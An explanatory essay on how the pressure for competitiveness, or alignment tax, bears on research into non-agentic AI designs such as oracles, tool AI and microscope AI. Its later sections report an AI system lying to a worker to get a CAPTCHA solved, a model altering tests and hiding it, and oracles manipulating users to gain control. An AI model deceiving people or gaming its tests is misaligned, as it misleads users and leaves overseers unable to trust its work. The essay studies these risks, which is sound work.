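# How the demand for competitiveness shapes research on non-agentic AI safety designs

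## What it means for a safer AI design to be competitive

Research on AI safety looks for ways to build powerful AI systems that do what people want without causing disasters. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions over many steps to reach a goal. An agent told to repair a fault in a company's website, for example, might read the code, edit it, run the tests and try again if any fail. Agents are useful because they need little supervision, but this also worries safety researchers. A system that plans towards a goal may deceive its supervisors, or stop them from switching it off, if that helps it reach the goal.

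A non-agentic design is an AI design meant to be useful without pursuing goals of its own in the world. Researchers have proposed several. An oracle would only answer questions. Comprehensive AI services would divide the work of one general agent among many bounded systems. Cognitive emulation would limit AI to human-like reasoning. Scientist AI would be a predictor with no goals that estimates what is true and leaves action to others. Rohin Shah (2019) presented other safety researchers with the general option of not building agents in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the sequel to a post on whether humans will build goal-directed agents.

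The common objection to all these designs is that somebody will build agents anyway, and since agents can do more, businesses and governments will choose them and leave the safer design unused. On this view, research on non-agentic designs is wasted unless every leading developer agrees to accept the disadvantages of using them. Safety researchers call these disadvantages the alignment tax, meaning what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by using a safe system instead of the best unsafe one. (Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want.) A safe design is competitive if its alignment tax is small enough that developers would use it without being forced to.

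### Christiano's requirement

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, turned this worry about adoption into a requirement on research. He wanted methods that are secure, competitive and scalable. With a secure method, an AI system never responds to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, and its designers can support that claim with arguments as well as tests. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) put scalability first among three properties they set for DeepMind's alignment work, because a method without it "can only serve as a stopgap".

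Competitiveness is the requirement that non-agentic designs have trouble meeting. Christiano remarked that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the question is how much one gives up. Ideally, a safe system should be as efficient and capable as the best system that anyone could build by any means. In his account, this means developers should not need much more data or computation, or have to do extra engineering in each new domain to keep the system aligned. The alignment method also should not force particular techniques on them or otherwise restrict their choices.

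He then gave a more exact and slightly weaker version, in which an alignment strategy succeeds if the extra resources it needs grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the total resources that go into the system. If R is the total and c(R) is the part that goes to alignment, including research and the overhead of running the system, then c(R)/R has to fall towards zero as systems become more powerful.

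Suppose the resources needed for alignment grow as the square root of a system's total resources. Alignment then takes 10 units out of 100 (10%), 100 out of 10,000 (1%), and 1,000 out of a million (0.1%), so its share shrinks as systems grow. If alignment instead takes a fixed 30% of resources, its share never shrinks, and the design fails the test however large the systems become.

Christiano's sublinear test concerns the share of a developer's budget that safety takes in the long run. A flat tax of 1% fails it, though few developers would refuse to pay 1%. A cost of R divided by its base-10 logarithm, where R is the budget, passes, though it takes half the budget at 100 units and still a sixth at a million. Developers choose between systems on the cost they face now, so passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be affordable this decade.

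Judging whether a safe system is competitive also requires choosing a system to compare it with. The best unsafe system of the future can't be used, because it doesn't exist yet. "An unaligned benchmark", an essay in the problem statement of *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a series on Christiano's own approach to alignment, instead picks one concrete and powerful way of building AI, accepts that it may be unsafe, and requires the safe alternative to match it. For a non-agentic design, the relevant benchmark is an agent, and the comparison has to cover the work that people would want an agent to do.

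Christiano sets the bar at full competitiveness partly because it leaves researchers less room to fool themselves. It is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will turn out to be. His example is a strategy that forbids developers to use some technique X. The strategy is clearly not competitive in general, because X might turn out to be the best technique available, but nobody can say in advance how much developers would lose by avoiding it. People easily decide that the loss will probably be bearable, and they are often too optimistic.

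Non-agentic designs rule out systems that pursue goals over many steps. Because they ban a whole type of system, they fail the competitiveness requirement in its general form, even before anyone runs an experiment. How badly they fail probably varies a great deal with the task. An oracle might be almost as useful as an agent for answering medical questions but nearly useless for running a warehouse.

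Christiano also argues that no single actor can safely rely on a method that makes its AI less efficient. If nobody knows how to build AI that is both safe and competitive, then everyone who uses AI has to trade efficiency against reliable control, and whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems. Regulation could prevent this race to the bottom. Christiano thought that enforcing such rules within one country was "a huge headache", and that enforcing them between countries was worse, because a country that held back its own AI industry out of caution would risk losing its lead to a less careful one.

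He expected society to eventually be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency in exchange for reliable alignment. But a larger loss would make the coordination problem harder, and he wanted the research community to make that problem as easy as possible. He wrote that his requirements are very demanding and significantly narrow the space of possible approaches, and he thought most research programs were very unlikely to satisfy them.

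### Several kinds of cost

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished between competitiveness in performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if its developers can have it ready as soon as the others, or not much later. From a brief search of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, Kokotajlo gathered that people who called an AI system competitive usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both.

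Whether performance, cost or date matters most depends on the kind of contest, and Kokotajlo sketched three. In one, the first system to pass a certain level improves itself so fast that its owners gain control of the future. A project that arrives 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In another, AI agents take over the world economy gradually, over several decades. The date hardly matters, and the designs with the best combination of performance and cost win. In the last, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and having the most capable AI advisers matters most, at nearly any price.

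He then assessed some safety proposals in these scenarios, warning that his verdicts were "mere hot takes". One was impact regularization, which modifies an AI system so that it deliberately avoids large effects on the world. He thought it competitive in the gradual economic takeover but very uncompetitive in the struggle between factions, because the adviser to a world leader must have an impact to be useful. The verdicts are guesses, but the method is also a good one for assessing non-agentic designs. A claim that such a design is uncompetitive is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the competitors.

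Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which was selling AI systems, drew similar distinctions in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) and put rough figures on them. His performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. He proposed measuring it by the extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the baseline. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to produce four answers on a tenth of all tasks, Leike put the tax at 40%, but by the same rule it should be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.

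Leike's development tax covers the researchers' time, computation and pay for people giving feedback that go into aligning a model. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. Most of that expense stays roughly constant as models grow, which makes it sublinear in Christiano's sense. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model, which has learned from text but not yet from people's feedback, and having an aligned one. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could align a model in three. He warned against extrapolating from this, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and the infrastructure for those was still in development.

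| What the safe system may be worse at | Kokotajlo | Leike | Two-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task well | performance | performance tax | performance competitiveness |
| Being cheap to run | cost | performance tax, measured in computation | performance competitiveness, loosely |
| Being cheap to build | cost | development tax | training competitiveness |
| Being ready in time | date | time-to-deployment tax | training competitiveness |

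The two-way split in the last column is the coarsest and the most useful for comparing designs. Evan Hubinger used it in 2020 to grade a set of safety proposals. Training competitiveness is how cheaply and quickly developers can build a safe system compared with its rivals. Performance competitiveness is how well the system does the tasks its rivals can do. Many non-agentic designs seem stronger on training competitiveness, because training a model to predict or to answer questions doesn't have to cost more than training an agent, but the resulting model may not be able to do as much.

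Leike's way of measuring the performance tax works when more computation can restore the lost ability, but it fits poorly when a design cannot act in the world at all. No amount of computation lets such a design act, so a person has to carry out its advice. The tax is then that person's time and slowness, and it grows as rival agents get faster. However, not every expense of making a system work properly counts as a tax. In a comment on Christiano's talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Shah pointed out that the term covers alignment but not competence, which is a separate branch of the problem. Builders of unsafe agents also have to spend money on making them competent.

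Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where several companies sell similar language models, because customers can easily switch between them. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safety restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and reached more users. He noted that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

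The alignment tax can also be negative. Human evaluators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt. Training InstructGPT to help its users made it both safer and easier to sell.

Some uses of AI face little market pressure. Leike's example is AI that does alignment research. Suppose that the alignment work for each new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget if an unaligned system did it. An aligned system with a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which is expensive but possible. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable here, depending on the actual numbers, because such a system does not have to win customers. Delay still matters, since alignment research has to keep up with the models it is for.

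### From adoption to research

The competitiveness premise is the claim that safety research should favour competitive designs, because others will not be used. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Developers will adopt a costly safe design only if their rivals adopt it too.
2. Rivals are unlikely to agree to bear large costs.
3. Research should go to designs that developers will adopt.
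4. So researchers should leave costly designs aside.

Steps 1 and 2 are close to what Christiano wrote, but Step 4 is stronger than anything in his essay. He asked for an emphasis on secure, competitive and scalable methods, but acknowledged that these requirements might prove infeasible. In that case, he said, understanding the obstacles well could guide less ambitious research and help people prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. He would also have accepted solutions that required weakening the goals slightly. He wanted to make coordination as easy as possible, which is a reason to reduce the competitive disadvantage of safer designs, and researchers can reduce a design's disadvantage only by working on it.

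The argument is weakest in the move from step 2 to step 3, because someone can accept the predictions in the first two steps and still reject the advice in the third. Steps 1 and 2 are predictions about what companies and governments will do with finished systems, while step 3 is advice about what researchers should study, under uncertainty, years before those systems are finished.

The leading developers are unlikely to agree to accept large sacrifices, but it could happen. If the chance is one in five, then in that fifth of cases they will need a design that justifies the sacrifices, and they may need it quickly. Step 2 alone cannot settle whether preparing for this is a good use of a researcher's year, because that also depends on how many others are already working on it and how much one more would add.

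Research can also help establish how much competitiveness a safer design gives up. If nobody can tell how uncompetitive a design will be, nobody can reliably separate the designs society would accept from those it wouldn't. Christiano's advice, given this ignorance, is to demand full competitiveness. Another approach is to build small versions and measure them. Wishful thinking is a risk with both approaches, but only measurement could show that an overhead everyone had assumed to be 200% was really 15%.

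Research on a non-agentic system can also be useful if the system never becomes the main product. The system could serve as a separate guardrail that estimates the risk of an agent's proposed action and can block it, while the agent still does the work that customers pay for. Or it could do safety research inside a laboratory, where, judging by Leike's figures, a very large tax may be tolerable. In such cases step 1 fails too, since a developer can use the system despite its tax without waiting for rivals.

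The chance of agreement may also depend on the research. It is plausible that governments are more likely to require a safe design if one exists and they can inspect it than if they have only a promise that somebody could develop it, but Christiano, Kokotajlo and Leike don't test this in their essays. The effect could be small, and a treaty might fail for reasons unrelated to engineering.

Step 3 may still be good advice if researchers are few and the chance of agreement is tiny. But it depends on those facts, and people usually state the premise without them.

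A commenter under Christiano's post objected that the requirements seem very difficult to satisfy and do not seem strictly necessary for good outcomes. The requirements follow a strategy of aiming for something known to be sufficient and weakening the aim only after finding a fundamental obstacle, but researchers may never find the obstacle even if it exists. The commenter imagined researchers spending several years on provably robust AI systems. Most of that work would be useless if provable robustness turned out to be impossible, nobody managed to show that it was impossible, and the systems people trained in practice were robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

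The example is about security, but the same could happen with competitiveness. Researchers might spend years trying to cut a tax from 20% to nearly zero when the world would have accepted 20%. Christiano partly answered this in his post. He saw a significant chance that the requirements are feasible, or nearly so, and thought that if they are impossible, knowing exactly why would also be valuable. He and the commenter disagreed about how far conceptual work can get in finding such obstacles. The commenter was pessimistic, but admitted being less sure when the question was put this way, because conceptual thinking has been very important in a few cases.

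### Two kinds of future

Much of the disagreement is about which future to prepare for. At one end of the range is a low-coordination world, where developers accept only a small safety tax because rivals would overtake them if they accepted a larger one. At the other is a high-coordination world, where law, treaty or agreement makes all the leading developers accept a large one. A design with a 2% tax has a good chance of adoption in both worlds, while one with a 300% tax has a chance only in the high-coordination world, except in uses outside the market such as Leike's alignment research.

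The future could fall anywhere in between, as Christiano's concession about "some efficiency cost" implies. Coordination can also offset some of a safe design's disadvantages and not others. Governments might agree that every developer must wait six months before releasing a new system, which would remove much of the disadvantage of being late but wouldn't help a safe design that performs worse once it is on sale. They might ban agents from running power grids but still allow them to write software.

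Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. People can try to reduce it, by making safe methods more competitive or by first developing the kinds of AI that are easier to align. Or they can try to get developers to accept it, through persuasion or agreements between them. Reducing the tax is useful however well developers coordinate, and it is nearly the only thing that works when they coordinate poorly. Getting everyone to accept the tax is of little use without a safe design worth adopting. A safe design whose tax is too high when coordination is poor may still be the best one available if everyone has agreed to accept its tax.

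## Oracles: AI that only answers questions

The simplest non-agentic design is the oracle, which only answers questions. It might work out how to treat a disease or rescue a failing bank, but a person has to read the answer and decide whether to act on it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

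Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared oracles with genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out one command and waits for the next, while a sovereign acts on its own, possibly pursuing long-term aims. He described two ways of constraining an oracle, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for a reading group on the book. Capability control limits what the oracle can do. Its builders might run it on a sealed computer with no network connection, so that its only output is text on a screen. Motivation selection shapes what the oracle tries to do, for instance by making it aim only to give true answers and to use no more than a fixed amount of computation.

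An oracle is easier to seal off than other kinds of AI because it needs little contact with the world. It can also be useful to owners who don't trust it, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take enormous computation, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. For other questions, the owners can check a random sample of the answers, at some expense. Neither method helps much with checking advice on running an economy or fighting a war.

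Bostrom also warned that a perfectly working oracle would give its operators great power, which they might misuse. Confinement doesn't make the system less capable, so someone could ask an oracle for the blueprint of a sovereign and then build it. An oracle protects people only as long as they read its answers critically and refuse to carry out the dangerous ones.

### A drug trial with an oracle and with an agent

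Suppose a company has a new drug and wants to know which of four doses works best. Its statisticians enter what they know about the drug into an oracle, which returns a trial plan with the number of patients, the dose for each group and the dates for reviewing the results. Staff read the plan, ask the oracle about anything that looks odd, take the plan to an ethics committee and enrol the patients. When the first results arrive, staff enter them and ask whether to change anything.

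An agent with access to the company's systems would write the plan, file the application, book the clinics and monitor the results. If one dose looked promising, the agent could assign the next patients to it the same afternoon. The law might still require people to approve the trial, but they would not have to approve every decision.

The oracle therefore takes up staff time and delays the company's trial. Suppose that treating and following the patients takes 100 weeks with either system, and that reading, checking and passing on the oracle's answers adds 10 weeks. The trial then takes 10% longer. Now suppose an agent can repair a piece of software in 100 steps of six seconds each, or 10 minutes in all. If a person has to read and carry out every step, at two minutes a step, the repair takes another 200 minutes, which makes it 21 times as long. These invented figures illustrate how much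 an oracle's alignment tax depends on the task. The tax is small when the work has to wait for something slower than a human reader, such as a patient's recovery, and very large when it doesn't.

Grace made a similar point about human oversight in general. Checking in with an AI once a day would probably be a small burden, but work could become very slow if a person had to understand every choice the system made about its own internal resources. She added that even drawbacks that are minor compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe may keep a supervised AI from competing with a more autonomous one.

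The delay can improve safety, because a doctor who reads the trial plan may notice that it gives a dangerous dose to patients with weak kidneys. But if the oracle has been right 500 times in a row, the doctor may stop reading carefully, and the delay then adds little safety.

### The exchange over tool AI

In the same year as the Oxford paper, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) took a more optimistic view. Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which researched AI risk. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents.

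Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and so could leave out the execution.

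He distinguished this from the oracles he had seen the institute discuss, which were agents trapped in a box, with their own goals that people hoped to control. A tool in his sense has no goals, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He believed this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way.

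Karnofsky also addressed an early form of the competitiveness objection. Some people had told him that teams racing for power would choose agents. He replied that a programmer who unleashes an agent to get ahead is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and is unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theories either. He suggested security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply counts against any safety method that slows a project down a lot, whether or not the method involves agents, but not against one that adds almost no burden, which is the kind Christiano later asked for.

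Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered that tools are much more complicated than they sound. Google Maps works on a known map and can evaluate any route, but a general planner faces far too many possible actions to examine them all. It has to search selectively, and its recommendations depend on details of the search that its users never see. Those recommendations are also hard to explain. If someone asks a chess computer why it chose a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted.

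If the designers tell the system to choose explanations that bring the user's beliefs closer to the truth, the system selects its words for their effect on a person, and that effect may not be what the designers intended. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient then dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

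Yudkowsky also thought that building a safe oracle would take mostly the same skills and insights as building a safe agent, while Karnofsky had assumed that the two kinds of work were further apart. This matters for the competitiveness premise because, if Yudkowsky is right, much of what researchers learn from oracle work will carry over to agents even if nobody ever uses an oracle.

Bostrom warns in his book that software could behave like an agent even though nobody meant to build one. This could happen if the software searches for a way to meet some criterion of success and also plans how to conduct the search. If the search is powerful enough, the best plan it finds might begin with getting more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argued that most oracles will have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating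 users through their answers. Among other remedies, they proposed an oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it, and one that can transmit only very little information, such as a choice from a short list. The later Scientist AI, also a question-answering design, is meant to avoid the problem by having no goals at all.

This safety objection is separate from the competitiveness objection. A hidden agent inside an oracle would be dangerous even if its owner had no rivals, and an agreement among all the leading developers to build only oracles would not remove the danger. Someone can also accept that a perfectly safe oracle is possible and still expect companies not to use it. Addressing the safety objection requires research on how to train and inspect oracles, while addressing the competitiveness objection requires research on how to reduce the disadvantages of using them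 or get developers to accept those disadvantages.

### Gwern's two claims

The best-known argument that oracles and tools would lose to agents is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated). Gwern argues that agents act faster and earn more because they don't have to wait for a person, and that they also become more intelligent because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments.

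The competition claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program in which a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision. However good the program becomes, the system can never decide more than twice as fast as it does now, which no trading firm could accept. In the drug trial above, people's reading takes only 10 of 110 weeks, so removing it would save little time.

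People may also start to make the results worse. In advanced chess, where human players compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess programs could improve until people had almost nothing to add because chess has fixed rules and every game ends with a clear result, which is true of few business or political decisions.

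Gwern also cites YouTube's switch from predicting the next video a user would watch to a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of some reward. The work's lead author called it the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". This is good evidence that reinforcement learning is worth using, but weaker evidence for removing human approval, because nobody approved each recommendation under the old system either.

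Gwern conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would always exist. This prediction about adoption doesn't establish that researchers should stop studying tools.

The capability claim is the more original one. Gwern argued that an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. So the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever actions help. Gwern noted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The argument also doesn't establish how large the difference is, and a tool that is 1% worse than an agent would be competitive by most standards.

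To show that the difference is large, Gwern listed many levels at which an AI system can make choices. While computing an answer, it can choose which parts of the input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from. It can also search for better settings or a better design for its own network, and run experiments in the outside world. Gwern counted all of these as actions and cited a lot of machine learning research in which such choices improved results.

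Most of these choices don't require a system that pursues its own goals in the world. Attention, the technique by which a network concentrates on some parts of its input, is an action in Gwern's sense, and every leading language model has it, including those that only predict text. An oracle can have attention, variable computing time and an automatically designed network, and still only answer questions. So much of Gwern's evidence concerns improvements that can also be made to tool AIs.

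Choosing what data to collect is a harder case. Gwern cited results on toy problems where a learner that picks its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε), instead of 1/ε, to reduce its error to ε. Suppose chemists want to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. If they test doses at random, they need on the order of 1,000 tests. If they always test the dose halfway between the highest known safe dose and the lowest known toxic one, they need about 10, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024.

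The saving is enormous, but an oracle can provide it too. It suggests the next dose, a chemist tests it, and somebody types in the result. Karnofsky gave this answer in 2012 to people who thought a tool would need to gather its own data. He wrote that it could report which data would be useful and why, and that people could let it collect some kinds automatically once they had seen that this was safe. An oracle could also help with medical trials. Gwern pointed out that adaptive trials, which change as results come in, can often stop after a fraction of the usual number of patients. Statisticians already run such trials. An oracle could write the rule for reassigning patients before the trial starts, and a simple program could apply it.

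A person can easily run ten tests by hand, but some kinds of learning need millions. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. Random movements almost never succeed, so a fixed set of recorded movements may contain no successes to learn from. The robot has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. The capability claim is strongest for work like this, because learning would be impossibly slow if a person had to approve every attempt.

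Even then, a system may be able to practise without acting on the outside world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional level to well above any human, partly because it could explore positions no person had ever played. It did all of this self-play on a simulated board. A developer could train a system this way and then sell it as an adviser to human players.

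If developers all agreed not to build agents, the competitive disadvantage would disappear, because nobody would lose customers to a rival's agent. Any loss of intelligence would remain, and every developer would share it. The larger that loss, the more a developer could gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

### Byrnes's five replies

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered the competitiveness objection in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). He assumed that people will learn to build capable and honest oracles, and discussed only whether competition makes it pointless to try. He labelled the post low-confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that it was old, had some errors and did not reflect his current thinking.

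If an oracle is too weak, its users can bootstrap by asking it how to improve the oracle, making the changes themselves and repeating the process with its successor. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that oracles will not be intelligent enough, but it does little about speed, because people who own agents can bootstrap as well. Suppose that each round of improvement takes six months with an oracle and two months with an agent. After two years, the oracle's users have finished four rounds and the agent's users have finished twelve. The oracle's users therefore need a long lead or rivals who have agreed to wait. Asking an oracle how to design a safe agent is more promising, since a laboratory could do that internally without having to sell the oracle.

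Byrnes then replied that society will have to solve the coordination problem at some point anyway. However good a safe AI becomes, he argued, somebody will be able to build a more powerful one by removing the restraints, so technical work alone can never end the race. Since oracles could provide many of the benefits of advanced AI, such as new technology and better decisions, he proposed going no further than oracles.

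He may well be right that the problem never goes away, but as Christiano argued, a larger sacrifice makes it harder to solve. The reply does show that a competitive design reduces the need for coordination but does not remove it. People who reject oracles for requiring an agreement should check whether the agent they prefer also requires one.

Byrnes also wanted a high technological barrier between the systems people use and the ones they forbid. If a company runs a restrained agent, a rogue employee might only have to delete the restraints. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, although he admitted that the barrier was probably not very high and might not exist. Language models have since shown how low it can be. In spring 2023, within weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-4, hobbyists wrote programs such as AutoGPT that fed a model's answers back to it as new instructions and connected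 it to the internet. These agents were unreliable, and companies had to train models further to make good ones. The need for further training is a barrier for a lone employee, but barely one for a large company or a government.

The reply that has held up best is that an oracle allows a clear rule that outsiders can check. Byrnes's version was that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." An inspector can check whether a system has a network connection or can run programs, which is much easier than judging whether an agent's effects on the world are small enough. Byrnes did not claim that the rule would be easy to enforce everywhere or sufficient on its own. He also wanted to exempt narrow systems such as ordinary robots and was unsure where to draw that line.

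One reader of Byrnes's post commented that people who are technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. If staff copy every answer from the screen into the company's systems without thinking, the oracle is running the company without breaking the rule. The same reader expected firms to insist that each upgrade still counted as narrow AI, particularly if forgoing it would help a competitor. Both problems are real, but rules for agents have them too, usually in a worse form. The oracle rule's advantage matters only if there is an agreement to enforce, and in a low-coordination world nobody checks compliance.

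Finally, Byrnes borrowed Christiano's argument that a solution may only need to last until newer ideas have made all present thinking about AI obsolete. He said he hated this argument and called it a cop-out, but he saw some truth in it. For oracles, a temporary solution is valuable if people use it during a dangerous period, but it has little value if agents replace oracles before the oracles are powerful enough to be dangerous or very helpful.

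Together, the replies make a much better case for an agreement on oracles than for oracles winning as products without one. The argument that a rule could be checked nearly reverses the usual objection, because it implies that work on oracles could make an agreement more likely to hold.

### From predictors to agents

Language models have since tested some of these predictions. GPT-3, released in 2020, only predicted how a text would continue. OpenAI and its rivals then used people's feedback to train such models to follow instructions, and ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, was in practice an oracle that answered questions typed by millions of users. At that point, Karnofsky's default picture looked fairly accurate. As late as 2023, people who had followed the argument still disagreed about who had been right, because GPT-4 was very capable but needed a lot of prompting to pursue a task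 over many steps.

Developers then used reinforcement learning much more, for instance on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result, and gave their models tools such as web browsers. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects examples of the commercial push for agents. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to agents, and Google announced agents that could learn a task from a single demonstration by a user. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of the tasks models could complete was growing exponentially. In July, two OpenAI researchers reported using their latest agent to train a better version of itself.

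As of late 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still use them to answer questions, but the same models can usually also take actions.

Events have therefore largely supported Gwern's claim about competition. Yudkowsky and Soares have their own reasons to stress the trend, but the company announcements independently show that customers wanted agents and developers hurried to supply them. Karnofsky was wrong to expect that software would by default stop at giving advice. Still, no law or agreement kept these companies from selling agents, so the result shows how oracles fare when there is little coordination. Byrnes could accept it and still argue for a rule.

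The record on capability is more mixed. Gwern had written that a tool only gives its best guess from a fixed set of data and cannot improve itself further. Yet language models got most of their broad knowledge and command of language from prediction on fixed collections of text. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at long chains of reasoning, as Gwern's argument would suggest, but much of that training used problems with checkable answers and took place on the developers' own computers. A company could train a model this way and still sell it only as an oracle, so demand for finished work explains why companies chose to sell agents better than the gain in intelligence does.

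Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, had replied to Gwern along these lines. His argument was about specialisation: it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a very large model to predict static data. He agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not argue for keeping humans in every loop. He compared GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to a forklift with a light adapter. The forklift was the predictor, on which OpenAI had spent 99.9% of the computation, and the adapter was the small amount of further training that turned it into a chatbot.

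The exact share is out of date, since developers now devote far more computation to reinforcement learning, but today's agents still start from a predictor trained on a huge collection of text. This supports research on non-agentic systems, because what researchers learn about making predictors honest and easy to inspect applies to a large part of every leading agent. This reliance on predictors also undermines Byrnes's hope for a technological barrier. If the predictor takes nearly all of the computation, somebody who has a good predictor can add the rest with relatively little more, though the barrier rises as reinforcement learning takes a larger share.

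The safety objection has also gained some support, though less directly. In his essay, Gwern admitted that the idea of a tool turning into an agent had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 learned to imitate agents so well purely from predicting text. In a test that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. It reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, and told the worker it had a vision impairment. Their supplement also covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by altering the tests it was supposed to pass and, according to users, hid the cheating.

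Both cases show that a system built on a text predictor can come up with deceptive plans that its developers never asked for. Neither system was a sealed oracle, because the model could do more than answer questions, by sending a message or editing files. But an oracle built on the same predictor could put such a plan into its answers, and the people reading them would have to notice it.

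## Microscope AI, STEM AI and predictors: designs graded for competitiveness

By 2020, safety researchers had many ideas for building advanced AI but few comparisons between them. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asked the same four questions about each proposal. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name. Two of his questions concern safety. One is whether people would like the result if a system really pursued its training objective (outer alignment), and the other is whether training produces a system that pursues that objective rather than another (inner alignment). The other two questions concern training competitiveness and performance competitiveness, a distinction he introduced.

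His version of training competitiveness allows some alignment tax. A method meets the standard if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. A team that is a year ahead could accept a four-month delay, for instance, but not a twelve-month one.

Hubinger required designs to be both safe and competitive. He noted that doing nothing is quite safe but doesn't reduce the danger from anyone else's AI. He left out global agreements not to build advanced AI because he was comparing ways of building it, so in effect he assessed the designs for a world with little coordination. He gave no scores or ranking, and most of his verdicts are conditions under which a design would be good enough.

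### Microscope AI

Hubinger took the idea of microscope AI from Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. Developers train a network to predict some body of data, and people then examine it with interpretability tools, which show what its parts respond to and how they work together. People use what the network has learned about the data to make their own decisions, rather than using the network as an adviser or an agent.

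Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict which patients will develop kidney failure. Used as an oracle, the network would estimate each patient's risk. With microscope AI, researchers would instead look inside the network and might find that it relies on an unusual combination of blood values that appears years before symptoms. They could test this pattern in a study and teach it to doctors, who would never need the network.

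Developers would also use the tools as a safety check during training, to confirm that the network only predicts, and would stop if they found it searching for ways to achieve something. Hubinger doubted that anyone can cleanly separate prediction from this kind of search. A network that can answer "what is the best action for this person to take?" probably has to run some kind of search to do so, which is close to Bostrom's worry about oracles.

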